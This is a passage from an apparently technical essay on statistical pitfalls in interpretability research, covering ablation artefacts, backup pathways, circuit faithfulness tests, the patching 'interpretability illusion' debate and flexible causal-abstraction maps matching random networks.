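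This may be because one direction doesn't contain all the information. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the embeddings for tokens of different lengths lie roughly on a circle with an additional oscillation, and the first three principal components capture only 70% of the variance between lengths. Removing one direction from such a curve leaves most lengths distinguishable. If Pythia-70M has similar embeddings, it could still count characters without the removed direction. The experiment would then show that the model doesn't need that direction, but not that it ignores token length.

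### A system with known structure

Ablation results are easier to interpret when the researcher already knows where the information is. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, built such a system. They encoded each integer a with a separate block of features for each of up to 16 primes from 3 to 59. The block for a prime p contains

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{p^{d+1}}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{p^{d+1}}\right),\quad d=0,\dots,5.$$

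A classifier then learned to compute (a + b) mod p from the blocks for a and b. For p = 23, it needs only the block for 23.

The ablations mostly identified the right block. Setting the relevant block to zero lowered accuracy by 0.60 to 0.92. Part of this range probably reflects differences in chance accuracy, since a classifier with no information is right a third of the time modulo 3 but only 4% of the time modulo 23.

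With up to eight primes, ablating an irrelevant block usually had no detectable effect. With ten or more, performance fell by 0.03 to 0.09 on average. Hwang and colleagues used one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The small losses could occur even if the classifier doesn't use the irrelevant blocks. A cosine and sine of the same angle always satisfy cos² + sin² = 1, so no number can produce the values (0, 0). Zeroing a block therefore gives the classifier an input that never occurs in training, which alone could change its answer. Patching in the block from another pair of numbers would avoid this problem.

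As a control, Hwang and colleagues scattered the same sines and cosines over the blocks at random. Ablating the block labelled with the relevant prime now reduced performance by 0.10 to 0.55, and ablating any other block reduced it by 0.14 to 0.46. The input contained the same information, but it no longer lined up with the blocks. If ablating single neurons in a language model has unspecific effects, the researcher may likewise have divided the activation into the wrong parts.

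### Many interventions and backup pathways

Testing thousands of features by intervention again requires a correction for multiple comparisons, and it takes a lot of compute. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered 27 × 16,384 = 442,368 neurons in GPT-J, too many to patch one by one, so they estimated the effects from gradients and kept 4,587. When they fixed all the others at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems.

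That joint result is a single test, but a researcher who picks neurons this way should measure it on problems with new numbers, because a hundred rewordings of "Is 91 prime?" would provide evidence about only one number.

Random directions can give a p-value, as random networks do, but testing 1,000 candidates with a Bonferroni correction would take 19,999 random directions, and the model would have to be run separately for each one. Choosing a few candidates by correlation first and intervening only on those takes less compute.

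Interventions can also miss real effects, because other components may compensate when researchers ablate one. McGrath and colleagues called this the "hydra effect". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

Suppose a model has two prime detectors and answers "prime" if either is active. For 97 both are active, so ablating only one doesn't change the answer, but ablating both does. A researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

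Patching one detector at a time can reveal it, but only in one direction. Giving either detector its value for 97 while the model processes 91 changes the answer to "prime". Giving either detector its value for 91 while the model processes 97 doesn't change the answer, because the other detector is still active. If the model required both detectors to be active, these results would be reversed, so it makes sense to patch in both directions.

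Backups also weaken the earlier conclusion from Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The value of a number was readable at many positions, so replacing it at one position left copies at others. The model may normally use a position even if it can do without it.

### Testing whole circuits

When many components work together, researchers often test them as a circuit, a subset of the network that supposedly performs the task. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much the output changes. If the change is small, the circuit is "faithful" to the full model.

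Faithfulness alone has no natural threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says Shi and colleagues (2024) have come closest to the statistical tests it recommends, because they added hypothesis tests to criteria such as faithfulness.

One could compare the faithfulness of a 50-component primality circuit with that of 99 random circuits of the same size. This test is easy to pass because most random circuits will leave out something essential, such as the components that process the question. A stricter test keeps those components in every circuit and randomises only the ones that supposedly deal with primes.

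The researcher should also remove components from the circuit one at a time to check that each is necessary. Without this check, a circuit could pass by including most of the network. Backup components complicate the check, because removing only one of two interchangeable detectors changes nothing.

If several incompatible circuits pass all these tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set instead of one favourite.

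### Patches that wake a dormant path

A patch can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when the patched direction combines two unrelated ones. The first distinguishes the two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second can change the output but is normally dormant, because it has the same value for both inputs.

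Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 0 for 91 and 4 for 97, and has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for both, and any positive value makes the model answer "prime". Patching from 97 to 91 along the direction

$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$$

adds (4/√2)w, so the activation changes from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The second coordinate is now 2, which neither number produces, and the model calls 91 prime. Copying the whole activation from 97 would give (4, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

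Such mixtures are easy to find inside MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP compresses 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the output. A search only for a patch with the desired effect can combine one of these dimensions with a dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent. In one MLP layer, they found a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

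They also found a direction that did encode the position. It lies in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They supported this result with further experiments on the mechanism, and they argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

Some of the researchers who developed causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search, disagreed with the diagnosis. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

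A small example shows why the definition is disputed. Suppose two neurons both have the value 0 for 91 and 4 for 97, and later layers add the first and subtract the second. The direction (1, 1) then distinguishes the numbers but has no effect on the output, while (1, −1) affects the output but has the same value for both numbers. The first neuron is an equal mixture of these two directions, so it meets the definition of an illusion, even though it distinguishes the numbers and pushes the output towards "prime".

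Makelov and colleagues discuss the possibility that two real effects cancel. They consider it implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair of effects. Whether or not they are right, patching the whole layer leaves the answer unchanged. If patching along one direction changes the answer but patching the whole layer doesn't, the researcher shouldn't claim that the layer normally supplies the answer.

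### Flexible maps and random networks

Causal abstraction extends patching from single features to whole algorithms. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "n is prime". They also propose an alignment map that turns an activation vector into new coordinates, some of which should represent that variable. They replace those coordinates with values from another input, convert the result back into an activation vector, and let the model continue. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model then gives the answer that the algorithm would give.

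Researchers usually estimate this accuracy from a random sample of inputs because testing every combination is often impractical, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes. The estimate therefore needs a confidence interval. If 190 of 200 independent interventions succeed, the estimated accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91% to 97%.

A high score is weak evidence if the map is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for it. The proof requires some conditions, chiefly that different inputs always have different activations and that every layer can lead to every output. The reason is similar to Cover's result for probes. If 91 and 97 have different activations, a flexible map can itself store which numbers are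 prime.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the name task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on networks with random weights. The researchers also found alignments in the two smallest trained models, which could not do the task. On a simpler problem about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy on a small random network, where guessing would give about 50%.

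Linear maps, by contrast, approached perfect accuracy in the largest Pythia model only late in training, roughly as the model's own performance improved. This supports restricting the map, but Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled rule for how complex the map can be, because a model could represent some variables non-linearly.

Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing a map on held-out numbers would reveal whether it had memorised a list of primes. But their experiments found high accuracy on held-out data even for random networks, so testing on new inputs is not enough by itself.

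For number features, restricting the map to a small linear subspace may be less limiting than it seems. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix and the character-count curve are both non-linear, but they fit into nine and six dimensions respectively, and researchers could change them by replacing the activation's components in those dimensions. A search for primality could allow similarly few dimensions, then repeat the same fitting and patching on random copies of the network for comparison.
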